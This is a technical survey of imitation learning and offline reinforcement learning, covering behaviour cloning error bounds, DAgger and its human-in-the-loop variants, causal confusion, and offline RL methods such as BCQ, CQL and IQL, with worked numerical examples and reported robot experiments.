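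Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe behaviour cloning as the dominant way to learn from demonstrations alone. It needs no reward function and doesn't require a half-trained policy to act in the world. Researchers call whoever produced the records the expert, but cloning copies the expert's bad habits along with the good ones. To do better than the expert, a method generally has to learn from recorded rewards too.

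### How a small error rate grows

If an image classifier mislabels one photograph, the mistake doesn't change the next photograph it sees. But if a model trained to copy an expert driver steers slightly too far left, it next sees the road from nearer the edge. The expert stayed in the middle, so the recordings contain few such views, and the model is more likely to make another mistake there.

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be a policy's expected total cost. Let ε be the clone's error rate on the states the expert visited, averaged over the steps. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that

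J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The clone follows the expert until its first mistake. The chance that a run contains a mistake is at most Tε, and a mistake can add at most T to the loss, so the expected extra loss is at most T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 100, which is uninformative because no policy can have a loss above 100.

A clone can reach the bound. A clone that always gets the first step wrong and copies the expert perfectly on the other 99 has an error rate of 1%. If that first mistake takes the car off the road for good, every run has a total cost of 100. If the clone instead has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at every step, the expected total cost is about 37.

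Mistakes can add up even when they are not fatal. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. During training it sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own previous prediction. If the items are 0s and 1s, a mistake makes the following predictions wrong too, until a second mistake cancels it. By Kääriäinen's formula, a learner with a 1% error rate in training gets about 29 of 100 predictions wrong in use, instead of 1.

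### Labelling the states the learner reaches

In the same paper, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The policy performs the task. For each state it reaches, the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken there.
3. The algorithm adds these examples to the dataset and trains a new policy on everything collected so far.
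4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for a number of rounds, it keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In an optional version, the expert controls a random share of the steps, and this share shrinks each round. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach.

DAgger resembles active learning because the examples the expert labels depend on the learner. But it has no rule for choosing which states to label, since the expert labels the states that the policy's own actions lead to.

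Its guarantee is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

where ε is now the lowest error rate that a single policy can achieve on the states from all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always steer back to the middle of the road at a cost of 1, then u = 1. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the term that grows with T is 1, compared with 100 for cloning. If a wrong action can send the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. The advantage of DAgger therefore depends on the expert being able to recover from the learner's mistakes.

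The guarantee has other conditions too. The expert must be available in every round and know what to do in situations a competent driver would not get into. A single policy must be able to imitate the expert across all the collected states, or ε will not be small. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have. Collecting the data also requires letting an unfinished policy act, which is easier to accept in a game than on a road.

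Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Further laps by the human driver did not improve the cloned policy, because they were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never after 15.

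In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings contained no examples of Mario standing right against one, and the cloned Mario often got stuck there. DAgger reached such states, collected labels for them and learned to get free. Its Mario travelled an average of about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

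The benefit was much smaller in a third test, on reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter as an extra input raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. Only a small part of each input depended on the classifier's own predictions, so mistakes could not accumulate much.

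### A guarantee without the horizon

For more than a decade, the difference between T² and T was the main theoretical argument for interaction. Foster and colleagues showed that part of it came from the way earlier researchers had analysed cloning. They consider a set Π of candidate policies that contains the expert's own, n recorded runs, and a total reward per run between 0 and R. If the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state, cloning with the log loss falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most about

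R · ln|Π| / n

The horizon does not appear in this formula. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there are a million candidates and 1,000 recorded runs. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.014 whether the task takes 10 steps or 10,000. The older analysis multiplies this by the horizon, which gives 1.4 for 100 steps. That bound is uninformative because rewards can differ by at most 1.

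The reason is easiest to see when all the candidates are deterministic too. Let p be the share of the expert's runs in which a candidate would disagree with the expert at least once. The chance that this candidate agrees with all n recorded runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so with enough runs only candidates with a small p remain. When one of these candidates acts on its own, it follows the expert until their first disagreement. It therefore departs from the expert in the same share p of runs, and loses at most R in each of them.

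The clone that is always wrong at the first step has an error rate of only 1%, but it departs from the expert in every run, so a single recorded run would eliminate it. The older bound takes the error rate as given, so it has to allow for such clones. Foster and colleagues look at whole runs. The log loss suits this because, summed over a run, it measures the probability that a policy gives to the expert's entire sequence of actions.

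If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R and the bound both grow linearly with the horizon, as DAgger's bound does. If the learner fits a separate policy for every step, ln|Π| also grows with the horizon, and the quadratic dependence returns. Quadratic dependence can also be unavoidable when the expert randomises, unless a condition similar to recoverability holds. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no interactive method can improve on log-loss cloning in general, so any advantage has to come from some further property of the set of policies.

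They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, BeamRider, by cloning experts trained with reinforcement learning. They varied the number of steps and rescaled the rewards to make the tasks comparable. The gap between clone and expert did not grow with the number of steps, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly.

The results for the kart and Mario do not contradict this, because those learners probably violated the main condition. The kart's steering was a linear function of a picture shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, which can hardly reproduce a human driver's steering exactly. Mario's expert used information that the learner could not see. If no candidate matches the expert everywhere, the learner has to be wrong somewhere, and it can find out through interaction which states it most needs to get right. Foster and colleagues expect interaction to have real benefits in practice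 and say that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain them.

### When actions are continuous

The argument about whole runs also relies on exact agreement with the expert. This is possible when the action is a button or a word, as it is for language models fine-tuned on written demonstrations. A robot that learns to apply a force of 2.37 newtons will apply 2.371 or 2.368, so by this measure it disagrees with the expert at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a formal example in which a learner that sees n exact values of a smooth function can learn it to within about 1/n, but may still be wrong at essentially every new point if only an exact match counts.

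What matters then is whether small errors die out or grow. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems in which disturbances die out exponentially fast, both when left alone and under the expert's control. Even so, they construct problems in which any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from the expert's runs can have an error in use of the order of

1.05ᴴ · (error on the expert's states)

where H is the horizon, until the error reaches a ceiling. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

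A simplified example shows why the error grows. Let x be a sideways error that is zero in every demonstration, and let u be the correction. In one world the next error is 0.5x + u, and the expert uses u = −x. In another it is 0.5x − u, and the expert uses u = x. Either expert halves the size of the error at every step, but a learner that picks the wrong correction multiplies it by 1.5, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 in 17 steps. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which world it is in, because x is zero in all of them. In this example the learner could safely do nothing, since the error halves by itself. The actual construction rules this out, because a learner that did nothing would imitate the expert badly on the states in the demonstrations.

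The result applies to every method that learns only from the fixed data, including offline reinforcement learning. However, it concerns worst cases, and the simulated walking robot that Foster and colleagues used showed no such growth, although it also had continuous actions. There are several ways around the result, such as committing to a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, or using a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. On a simulated version of the hard problem, a diffusion policy drifted less than an ordinary clone, and one that committed to 4 or 8 actions at a time drifted less still. Doing nothing eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system settles by itself. If the system is unstable when left alone, more complex policies are not enough, and the worst case affects every method that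 learns only from demonstrations.

Another solution is to use more varied demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the expert's runs are spread out enough and the expert keeps the system stable. An earlier method, DART, creates this spread by adding noise to the expert's controls, so that the recordings include small errors and their corrections. But this makes the robot harder to control, and someone has to choose the amount of noise. In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) instead add the noise afterwards, to recordings of the expert's corrections, and estimate the amount from the policy's own errors. In simulations of a robot reaching for a lever in a cramped engine room, their method did as well as the best noise level found by a full search. The expert was a planning program, so these tests do not show how well the method works with human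 corrections.

### The driver that watches the brake light

A clone can also fail because it learns to base an action on the wrong cue. Suppose a driver brakes for pedestrians, and the camera also records a dashboard light that comes on when the car brakes. A minute of recording contains 600 decisions and one stop. The light comes on one decision after the braking starts and goes off one decision after it ends, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only twice, an error rate of 0.3%. A rule that looks for pedestrians but misjudges 1% of the pictures has a higher error rate on the recordings, so training favours the light. When the clone drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the clone never starts to brake.

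Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described this problem in 2019 and called it causal confusion. The light is an effect of the previous action, and it predicts the next one because drivers usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. More recordings of the same kind do not help, because the light predicts braking just as well in those. If some candidate matched the expert exactly, then with enough data it would predict the expert's actions better than the light rule, and the guarantee of Foster and colleagues would apply. The confusion arises when the correct rule is hard to learn precisely and the misleading one is easy.

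De Haan and colleagues tested this on simple control problems and Atari games. They trained some clones on the ordinary observations and gave others the previous action as an extra input, drawn on the screen as a number in the games. All the clones predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings kept out of training. But when the clones acted for themselves, those that could see the previous action needed far more recordings to reach the same score, or never reached it. Testing on held-out recordings cannot detect the problem, because the previous action predicts the expert's next action just as well there as in the training data.

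De Haan and colleagues' repair has two stages. They first train one network while hiding random subsets of its inputs and giving it a record of which inputs are hidden. This produces a policy for every subset, including one that uses the pedestrian but not the light. For pictures, they compress the image into a small number of factors and hide those. They then use interaction to find the right subset. With 20 inputs there are about a million subsets, too many to try one by one, so they run the policy with various subsets, fit a model in which each input adds to or subtracts from the score, and favour the subsets with high predicted scores.

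If the learner can query an expert but has no score, it can ask about the states where policies using different subsets of the inputs disagree most. This is the committee rule from active learning. With a pedestrian ahead and the light off, one policy brakes and the other drives on, so a single answer from the expert favours the right policy. DAgger can also correct the confusion, since the clone will drive towards pedestrians with the light off and the expert will label those states "brake". But DAgger collects labels for every state the clone reaches, whereas the targeted method needs only enough answers to decide which inputs to use.

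The repair assumes that the real cause is among the inputs. If the driver braked because of a siren that the camera did not record, no subset of the inputs would give the right policy. The repair also assumes that the compressed factors represent causes separately. If one factor mixes the pedestrian with the light, hiding that factor removes both.

### Human takeover on real robots

A person watching a kart can supply the one steering value it needs. Labelling is much harder for a two-armed robot, because a person looking at a recording has no obvious way to specify how every joint should have moved. Wang and Kantor add that a system that constantly switches between the expert and the policy is hard for a human to control. Robot researchers therefore often use human-gated DAgger, in which a person watches the robot, takes over when something goes wrong and hands control back afterwards. But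 long stretches of human control can take the robot away from the states the policy would reach by itself.

Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboCopilot*, built a system for this with a two-armed mobile robot and a pair of control arms. While the policy is in charge, the control arms move along with the robot's arms, so the operator can take over at any moment without a jump. They compared ordinary cloning with takeover, using the same number of recorded runs for both. The table shows the results with the most runs, after they had retrained the policy from scratch on all the data:

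| Task | Recorded runs | Success with cloning | Success with takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put metal bars in a bin | 36 | 67% | 78% |
| Carry a bar to a distant bin | 20 | 58% | 92% |
| Complete a four-step kitchen task | 45 | 0% | 30% |

In the kitchen task, the robot had to open a cabinet, take out a toy tomato, put it in a pot and turn a dial. Cloning succeeded 5% of the time with 15 runs and did not improve with 30 or 45. Takeover also needed less human control, with the operator controlling the robot for roughly 10,800 of about 20,800 recorded steps (52%), compared with all 25,700 for cloning.

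These experiments are small, and the 67% and 78% represent 12 and 14 successes from 18 test positions. In the carrying task, the operators noticed which starting positions the policy failed from and used those for further training, so some of the improvement may come from better starting positions rather than from corrections. The count of human-controlled steps leaves out the time the operator spent watching. In simulations with a trained policy in place of the human, the benefit depended on the task. For moving a can, takeover and cloning both reached 93% with 40 runs, while for a two-armed transport task with 20 runs, takeover reached 97% and cloning 70%.

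### Robots that ask for help

Human takeover requires someone to watch the robot all the time. Alternatively, the robot can decide when it needs the expert. SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict when the policy's action would be far from the expert's, and gives the expert control in those states. LazyDAgger uses two thresholds, a high one for calling the expert and a lower one for returning control, so that the robot doesn't switch back and forth around a single value.

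*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second model with a region around the expert's usual path. The policy may act differently from the expert as long as it stays well inside this region. In four simulated control tasks, the method switched significantly less often than LazyDAgger and performed similarly. Its results depend heavily on the size of the region. If the region is too narrow, the expert does nearly everything and the method becomes ordinary cloning, but if it is too wide, training stops before the policy is good. The method also requires an estimate of how far into the task the robot is, which is difficult to get if some runs go faster than others.

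When a robot asks for help, it can also show the teacher what it intends to do. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), an uncertain robot marks on a picture where it plans to pick something up and put it down. If the plan is right, the teacher approves it, and it becomes a new training example with little effort from the teacher. If the plan is wrong, the teacher marks the correct positions. The teacher can also relabel a wrong plan as an example of a different task. For instance, if the robot has to insert a red bolt but plans to pick a green one, the teacher can relabel the plan as an example of inserting a green bolt.

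The user also sets a target for how often the robot should ask. The target can be a sensitivity, which is the share of bad plans that lead to a request. If the target is 90% and the robot asks at random 20% of the time, the uncertainty threshold has to catch 87.5% of the bad plans, because the random requests catch a fifth of the remaining 12.5%. The system keeps adjusting the threshold as the policy improves.

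Luijkx and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that inserted bolts of four colours into seven places on a model engine. Across 150 demonstrations, requests for help kept the combined success rate of robot and teacher high while the robot was still learning, and later most of the new examples were approved plans. In simulated tasks, the system did as well as or better than other methods that ask for help, with far fewer corrections from the teacher. The method works only when a person can judge a plan before the robot carries it out, which is feasible for picking up a bolt but not for a controller that makes many decisions a second. Luijkx and colleagues leave the mental effort of answering requests for future studies with participants to examine.

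Asking the teacher only when the robot is uncertain assumes that its uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes. A driving model that has learned to rely on the brake light may assign high confidence to not braking, even when it should brake, and so would not trigger a request. The random requests guard against this by also collecting the teacher's judgement of high-confidence plans. Retraining gives the most weight to recent high-confidence plans that were wrong.

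## Offline reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning, unlike behaviour cloning, uses the recorded rewards. Its data are transitions (s, a, r, s′), each with a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state.

Most methods estimate Q(s, a), which here means the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman equation expresses this value in terms of the values one step later:

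Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Q-learning starts with arbitrary values and, for each transition in the data, moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state s′. The finished policy picks the action with the highest Q in each state. Fitted Q evaluation uses the same kind of target, but averages over the actions of a given policy instead of taking the maximum. Since the Q-learning update does not depend on who chose the recorded action, a programmer can turn a standard algorithm into an offline one by loading the dataset into its memory and switching off data collection, but Levine and colleagues warn that this often does not work.

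### Routes that nobody took

Suppose one traveller went from A to B to C, another went from D to B to E, and only arriving at E earns a reward, of 1. With γ = 0.9, the values are

- B to E: Q = 1
- B to C: Q = 0
- A to B: Q = 0 + 0.9 · max(1, 0) = 0.9

The learned policy goes from A to B to E, a route nobody took, which is called stitching. A clone trained on the same records picks C or E with equal probability at B, so it reaches E only half the time. Removing the unsuccessful trip from the data would not solve this, because the clone would then have no example of what to do at A.

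Levine and colleagues suggest that a robot with records of making one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers could learn to make a soup with onions and carrots. Kumar and Singh (2021) report a real example in *Offline reinforcement learning: how conservative algorithms can enable new applications*. Their robot had data on taking an object out of an open drawer and separate data on other behaviour. They assigned the other behaviour a reward of zero throughout. No recording showed the robot opening a drawer and then taking something out. The learned policy did both in 7 of 8 trials, while the best method based on cloning never succeeded.

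Stitching works only if B is really the same state in both records. If the traveller from D had a ticket that E requires, and the records omit tickets, the learned route from A to E will fail.

### How overestimates build up

Suppose every state has ten untried actions, each with a true value of 0. The network still outputs a value for each one, with independent, normally distributed errors that have mean 0 and variance 1. The update uses the largest of the ten values, which is 1.54 on average.

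The first round of targets is therefore too high by 0.9 · 1.54 = 1.39. In the second round, the network's values are already 1.39 too high on average, and the maximum adds another 1.54, so the new targets are too high by 0.9 · (1.39 + 1.54) = 2.63. The average overestimate b stops growing when

b = 0.9 · (b + 1.54)

which gives b ≈ 14, although every true value is still 0.

An online learner that overestimates an action's value can try the action, get a low reward and correct its estimate, but an offline learner can't collect the new data this requires. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this kind of mistake extrapolation error and identifies three causes. First, the action may be missing from the data. Second, if the data contain only a few examples of it, their outcomes may be unrepresentative. Third, training weights each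 state and action by how often it occurs in the data, so the network may be inaccurate for the states and actions most common under the new policy.

One study tested DDPG, a standard algorithm, on a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. DDPG trains one network to estimate Q and another to choose actions with a high Q. The study trained it offline on a varied dataset of a million steps, on an expert's recordings, and on the data of another DDPG agent that was learning at the same time. In every case, it did much worse than the agent that collected the data. With the expert's recordings, it soon began to choose actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged. Kumar and Singh show cases where the estimated return reached about 10 billion while the true return was negative.

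These robots have continuous actions, so a dataset can never include them all, but the problem also occurs when the set of actions is small. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on datasets from Atari games, each recorded by a single policy, and found that the algorithms scored lower than the policy that had recorded the data.

### Staying close to the recorded actions

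One remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that the data contain for the next state. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, if outcomes are deterministic and the dataset consists of complete episodes, the learner then converges to the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. From any state in the data, this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. Stitching is still possible, because the data contain both A to B and B to E. When outcomes are random, however, one record of an action is not enough to estimate its value. If the only patient who got a certain drug recovered, the learner would conclude that the drug always works.

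A robot almost never repeats exactly the same action, so Fujimoto and colleagues built a version for continuous actions, BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning). It trains a generative model to produce candidate actions similar to those recorded in similar states, adjusts each candidate by at most a small amount Φ, and picks the one with the highest Q. BCQ is equivalent to behaviour cloning when there is one candidate and Φ = 0, and to ordinary Q-learning when neither the number of candidates nor the adjustment is limited. BCQ also trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower of their two estimates, which makes the policy less likely to enter states where the estimates disagree.

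BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task, though cloning did better on pure expert data. In one test, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert, while cloning and standard reinforcement learning did poorly. A version of BCQ for discrete actions also scored highest in the Atari comparison.

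TD3+BC, published by Scott Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu in 2021, is simpler. It adds a cloning term to a standard algorithm, TD3. As Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, write it, the policy maximises the average over the dataset of

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The first term favours actions with high estimated values, and the second penalises the policy for departing from the recorded action a. When λ is small, the method is close to behaviour cloning.

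The penalty also applies when the recorded actions are bad and the value estimates are right. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the recorded actions are not optimal, the learned policy cannot be optimal for any finite λ. In its test problem, the best action is (0, 0) and the recorded actions are centred on (2, 2). If Q is minus the squared distance from (0, 0), both coordinates of the learned action equal 2/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, the policy picks (0.5, 0.5), even though it has the exact value function.

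The paper proposes replacing some recorded actions during training with the policy's own when the value function rates them higher. This raised TD3+BC's score on one hopping dataset from 98.0 to 111.6, on a scale where an expert scores 100. It usually improved the other methods tested too, but a few scores fell slightly.

### Pessimistic value estimates

A learner can also leave the choice of actions free but lower the estimated values of those with little support in the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does this by adding a penalty to the usual training error. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, gives the simplified objective, in which the network minimises

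α · ( E[ ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a) ] − E[ Q(s, a) for recorded a ] ) + Bellman error

The Bellman error is the squared difference between Q and its target. The penalty's sum covers all actions in a recorded state, and the logarithm of that sum is close to the largest Q when one action's Q is much higher than the rest. Suppose the recorded action has a Q of 1 and two untried actions have 5 and 0. The penalty is ln(e¹ + e⁵ + e⁰) − 1 ≈ 4.0, and about 98% of its downward pressure is on the action valued at 5. If training lowers that value to 0, the penalty falls to 0.55. The penalty therefore mainly affects untried actions with a higher Q than the recorded one.

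With a suitable α, the estimated return of the learned policy is no higher than its true return. Kumar and Singh tested CQL on mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal, using recordings that contain no complete solution. CQL succeeded in more than 50% of attempts in the medium maze and more than 14% in the large one. Cloning, BCQ and several other methods made no real progress in either. Kumar and Singh suggest that methods like BCQ are too restrictive, because they need not forbid an untried action whose estimated value is already low.

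When there are few enough states and actions to count the records of each pair, a learner can subtract a penalty such as 1/√n from an action's estimated value, where n is the number of records of that action in that state. If one drug cured the only patient who received it and another cured 80 of 100, their penalised values are 1 − 1 = 0 and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The learner picks the second drug, although the first has a higher cure rate in the data.

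Model-based methods apply the same idea to a learned simulator. They train several networks to predict the next state and the reward, then train the policy on simulated experience. The policy may exploit the simulator's errors, so a method called MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) replaces the predicted reward with

r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u measures the networks' uncertainty. If one treatment has a predicted reward of 4 and an uncertainty of 1.5, and another has 3 and 0.1, then with λ = 1 the second is better, at 2.9 against 2.5. A related method, MOReL, ends the simulated episode with a large penalty when the networks disagree too much. These methods can give useful values to combinations that nobody recorded, provided the networks generalise well and their uncertainty estimates are reliable. Networks that share a mistake will agree with one another and incur little penalty.

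### Learning without evaluating untried actions

The update needs the value of the best action in the next state, but it can estimate this without looking at any untried action. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine published in 2021, learns a second function V(s) by minimising

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

over recorded actions only. Here 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. With a larger τ, the loss counts errors more heavily when V is too low, so V moves towards the best recorded action. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, τ = 0.9 gives V = 0.9.

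IQL then fits Q(s, a) to r + γ · V(s′) and repeats both steps. To get a policy, it clones the recorded actions with weights of exp(β(Q − V)). With β = 3 in the example, the better action has about 20 times the weight of the worse one, so the policy takes it about 95% of the time instead of half the time. Stitching still works because V(B) is close to the value of going to E. But the policy mostly chooses among recorded actions, so it is less able to find a better one that was not recorded.

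Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses no value function. It trains a sequence model to predict each recorded action from the previous states and actions and from the return earned over the rest of the episode. To use the model, someone sets a high target return, and the system subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. This avoids the repeated maximum but can prevent stitching. Suppose a third traveller went from A to F and earned 0.5 there. The best recorded return from A is then 0.5, so a model given a target of 1 will probably go to F. Q-learning would go to B, because its estimate is 0.9 for B and 0.5 for F.

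### How much coverage is enough

The theory of offline reinforcement learning measures coverage by comparing what a policy does with what the data contain. Let d*(s, a) be the share of the best policy's steps in which it takes action a in state s, and μ(s, a) the share of the dataset with that state and action. The coverage constant C* is the smallest number for which

d*(s, a) ≤ C* · μ(s, a) for every s and a

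If the best policy gives drug B to relapsed patients in 20% of its steps, but only 2% of the records show this, C* is at least 10. If no record shows it, C* is infinite. Older results generally required the data to cover every policy the learner might consider. With pessimism, the data only need to cover the best policy, because the learner gives low estimates to poorly covered policies and so avoids them.

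Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, use C* to bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best return. They assume a finite set of |S| states, N recorded transitions and a total return of at most 1. The effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are

cloning: (C* − 1) · H/2 + |S|H/N
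pessimistic offline learning: √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N

With 100 states, γ = 0.99 and a million transitions, |S|H/N is 0.01. If the data come from the best policy, C* is 1, and the bound is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline learning. If C* is 2, the first term for cloning is 50, so its bound guarantees nothing, while the bound for offline learning rises only to 0.16. More data reduce both terms of the offline bound but not the first term for cloning, because cloning also copies the flaws of the policy that produced the data.

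These bounds assume that the learner estimates each state separately. With too many states for that, it has to generalise, usually by describing each state and action with a list of d features. One might hope that good coverage of the features would then be enough. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that it is not. They assume that the value function of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of the features, and that the data vary as evenly as possible across all d of them. If there is only one decision, this is ordinary linear regression, and a number of samples polynomial in d is enough. With H decisions, any algorithm may need on the order of

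(d/2)ᴴ

samples just to estimate the value of a given policy. With 8 features, that is about a million samples for 10 decisions and a trillion for 20.

A simplified version of the construction shows why. Each step has four basic states with one feature each, plus a mixed state that has all four features at a strength of 1/2. The basic states all lead to the mixed state at the next step, but the data contain only basic states. If the learner's value for the next mixed state is wrong by ε, its values for all four current basic states are also wrong by ε. The value of the current mixed state is half their sum, so it is wrong by 4ε/2 = 2ε. The error doubles at each step, so after 10 steps it is about 1,000 times its original size. Since averaging n samples reduces an error only by a factor of √n, compensating takes about a million times as many samples.

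The data in this example cover every feature but not the states that the policy visits, so the example does not contradict the bounds based on C*. Wang and colleagues conclude that offline learning requires either data close to what the new policy would produce or a stronger assumption about the features. One such assumption is that applying the Bellman update to any weighted sum of the features gives another weighted sum of them. This is a worst-case result, and real problems may be easier, but it shows that a dataset good enough for supervised learning with the same features can be far too small for a long series of decisions.

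### When it beats cloning

If the data come from the best policy, offline reinforcement learning has no general advantage over cloning. Kumar and colleagues prove that every offline algorithm then has a worst-case shortfall of at least about |S|H/N, which cloning already achieves up to logarithmic factors. N transitions make up roughly N/H full runs, so the shortfall is about |S| divided by the number of runs, regardless of their length. This is consistent with the result of Foster and colleagues on cloning without a horizon penalty.

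Kumar and colleagues find that offline learning has the advantage over cloning under conditions that include noisy data from a long task and a sparse reward. With enough noise in the data, the learner sees the results of many different actions and can do better than a clone trained on the same amount of expert data. A sparse reward, such as a single signal for success at the end, keeps the total return from growing with the length of the task.

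The third condition is that few states are critical, meaning many actions are good enough in most states. A robot crossing a wide room can take many paths, but it has to steer accurately through the door. Cloning trains the robot to reproduce the expert's exact path across the room, whereas a value function can show that the differences between these paths hardly matter. Expert data can meet the second and third conditions, but the advantage also depends on C* being slightly above 1. This is common in practice because human experts make occasional mistakes and the starting states in use may differ from those in the data.

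Kumar and colleagues also report that offline reinforcement learning outperformed cloning in experiments with robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games, including some with equal amounts of expert data. They cite several studies by other researchers in which cloning did better, sometimes after the experimenters kept only the runs with the highest returns.

Some of these results depend on how flexible the cloned policy is. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained on squared error learns the average and drives straight into the obstacle. In 2021 Pete Florence and colleagues trained a network to score every possible action, so that left and right can both score well. On tasks with human demonstrations from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, this clone matched or beat the leading offline methods without using rewards. In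 the original D4RL experiments, offline learning had done better than cloning on such tasks. Kumar and colleagues suspect that differences in tuning explain the disagreement, so benchmarks of this kind do not show which approach is better.

Guillen-Perez compared the two approaches on driving, using about 200,000 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each scene lasted nine seconds, with ten decisions a second. The policy received the car's own motion, the 15 nearest road users, the lanes, the traffic signals and ten points along the route the human driver took. The strongest clone and the CQL policy used the same transformer architecture. For CQL, Guillen-Perez also wrote a reward function that favoured progress along the route and penalised near-collisions and uncomfortable movements.

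In 1,000 new scenes in a simulator, the CQL policy had 3.2 times the clone's success rate and collided 7.4 times less often. This fits the theory, because a clone can drift away from the recorded path, while CQL uses the rewards to learn which deviations are dangerous. But part of the gain may come from the reward function, which gave CQL knowledge about safe driving that the clone did not have. The ratios also depend on how well the clone performed, and simulated scenes cannot establish how safe either policy would be on a road.

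### A billion transitions

In supervised learning, larger datasets and models usually improve performance steadily. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether the same holds for offline reinforcement learning. They generated up to a billion transitions for each of four simulated tasks, a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks were rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm, walking a humanoid robot through a giant maze, and solving two versions of a puzzle in which pressing a button also switches the neighbouring lights. The datasets contained random activity, such as moving cubes around, and the policy had to reach whatever goal the experimenters gave it.

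The experimenters made the tasks as favourable to the learner as they could. The policy received exact positions instead of camera images, and they removed test goals that might have required it to generalise beyond the data. They trained policies with four methods: IQL, a flexible form of cloning, a method that combines Q-learning with a cloning penalty, and CRL, which learns values by contrasting states that followed an action with states that did not.

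None of the four methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes. As the dataset grew, performance often stopped improving well below 100%. The methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts, so the type of data was probably not the problem. Park and colleagues also trained a network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. The larger network did better on some tasks but did not solve them, and none of nine other changes to the training made a substantial difference.

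They attribute the failure mainly to the horizon. Each Bellman target contains an estimate of the next value, so a small bias accumulates over many steps. To test this, they built a combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary targets with n-step targets:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · max Q(sₙ, a)

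With n = 64, information about the goal can travel 4,096 steps in only 64 successive updates. If each update added a bias of 0.01 without discounting, the total would be 0.64, compared with 41 for one-step updates. As the lock got longer, performance fell faster with one-step targets than with 64-step targets.

Shorter horizons also helped on the robot tasks. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, performed best overall. It splits a task between two cloned policies, one to propose intermediate goals and one to reach them. A value function learned from recorded behaviour chooses among the proposed goals. Each policy therefore makes fewer decisions in a row than the original task requires.

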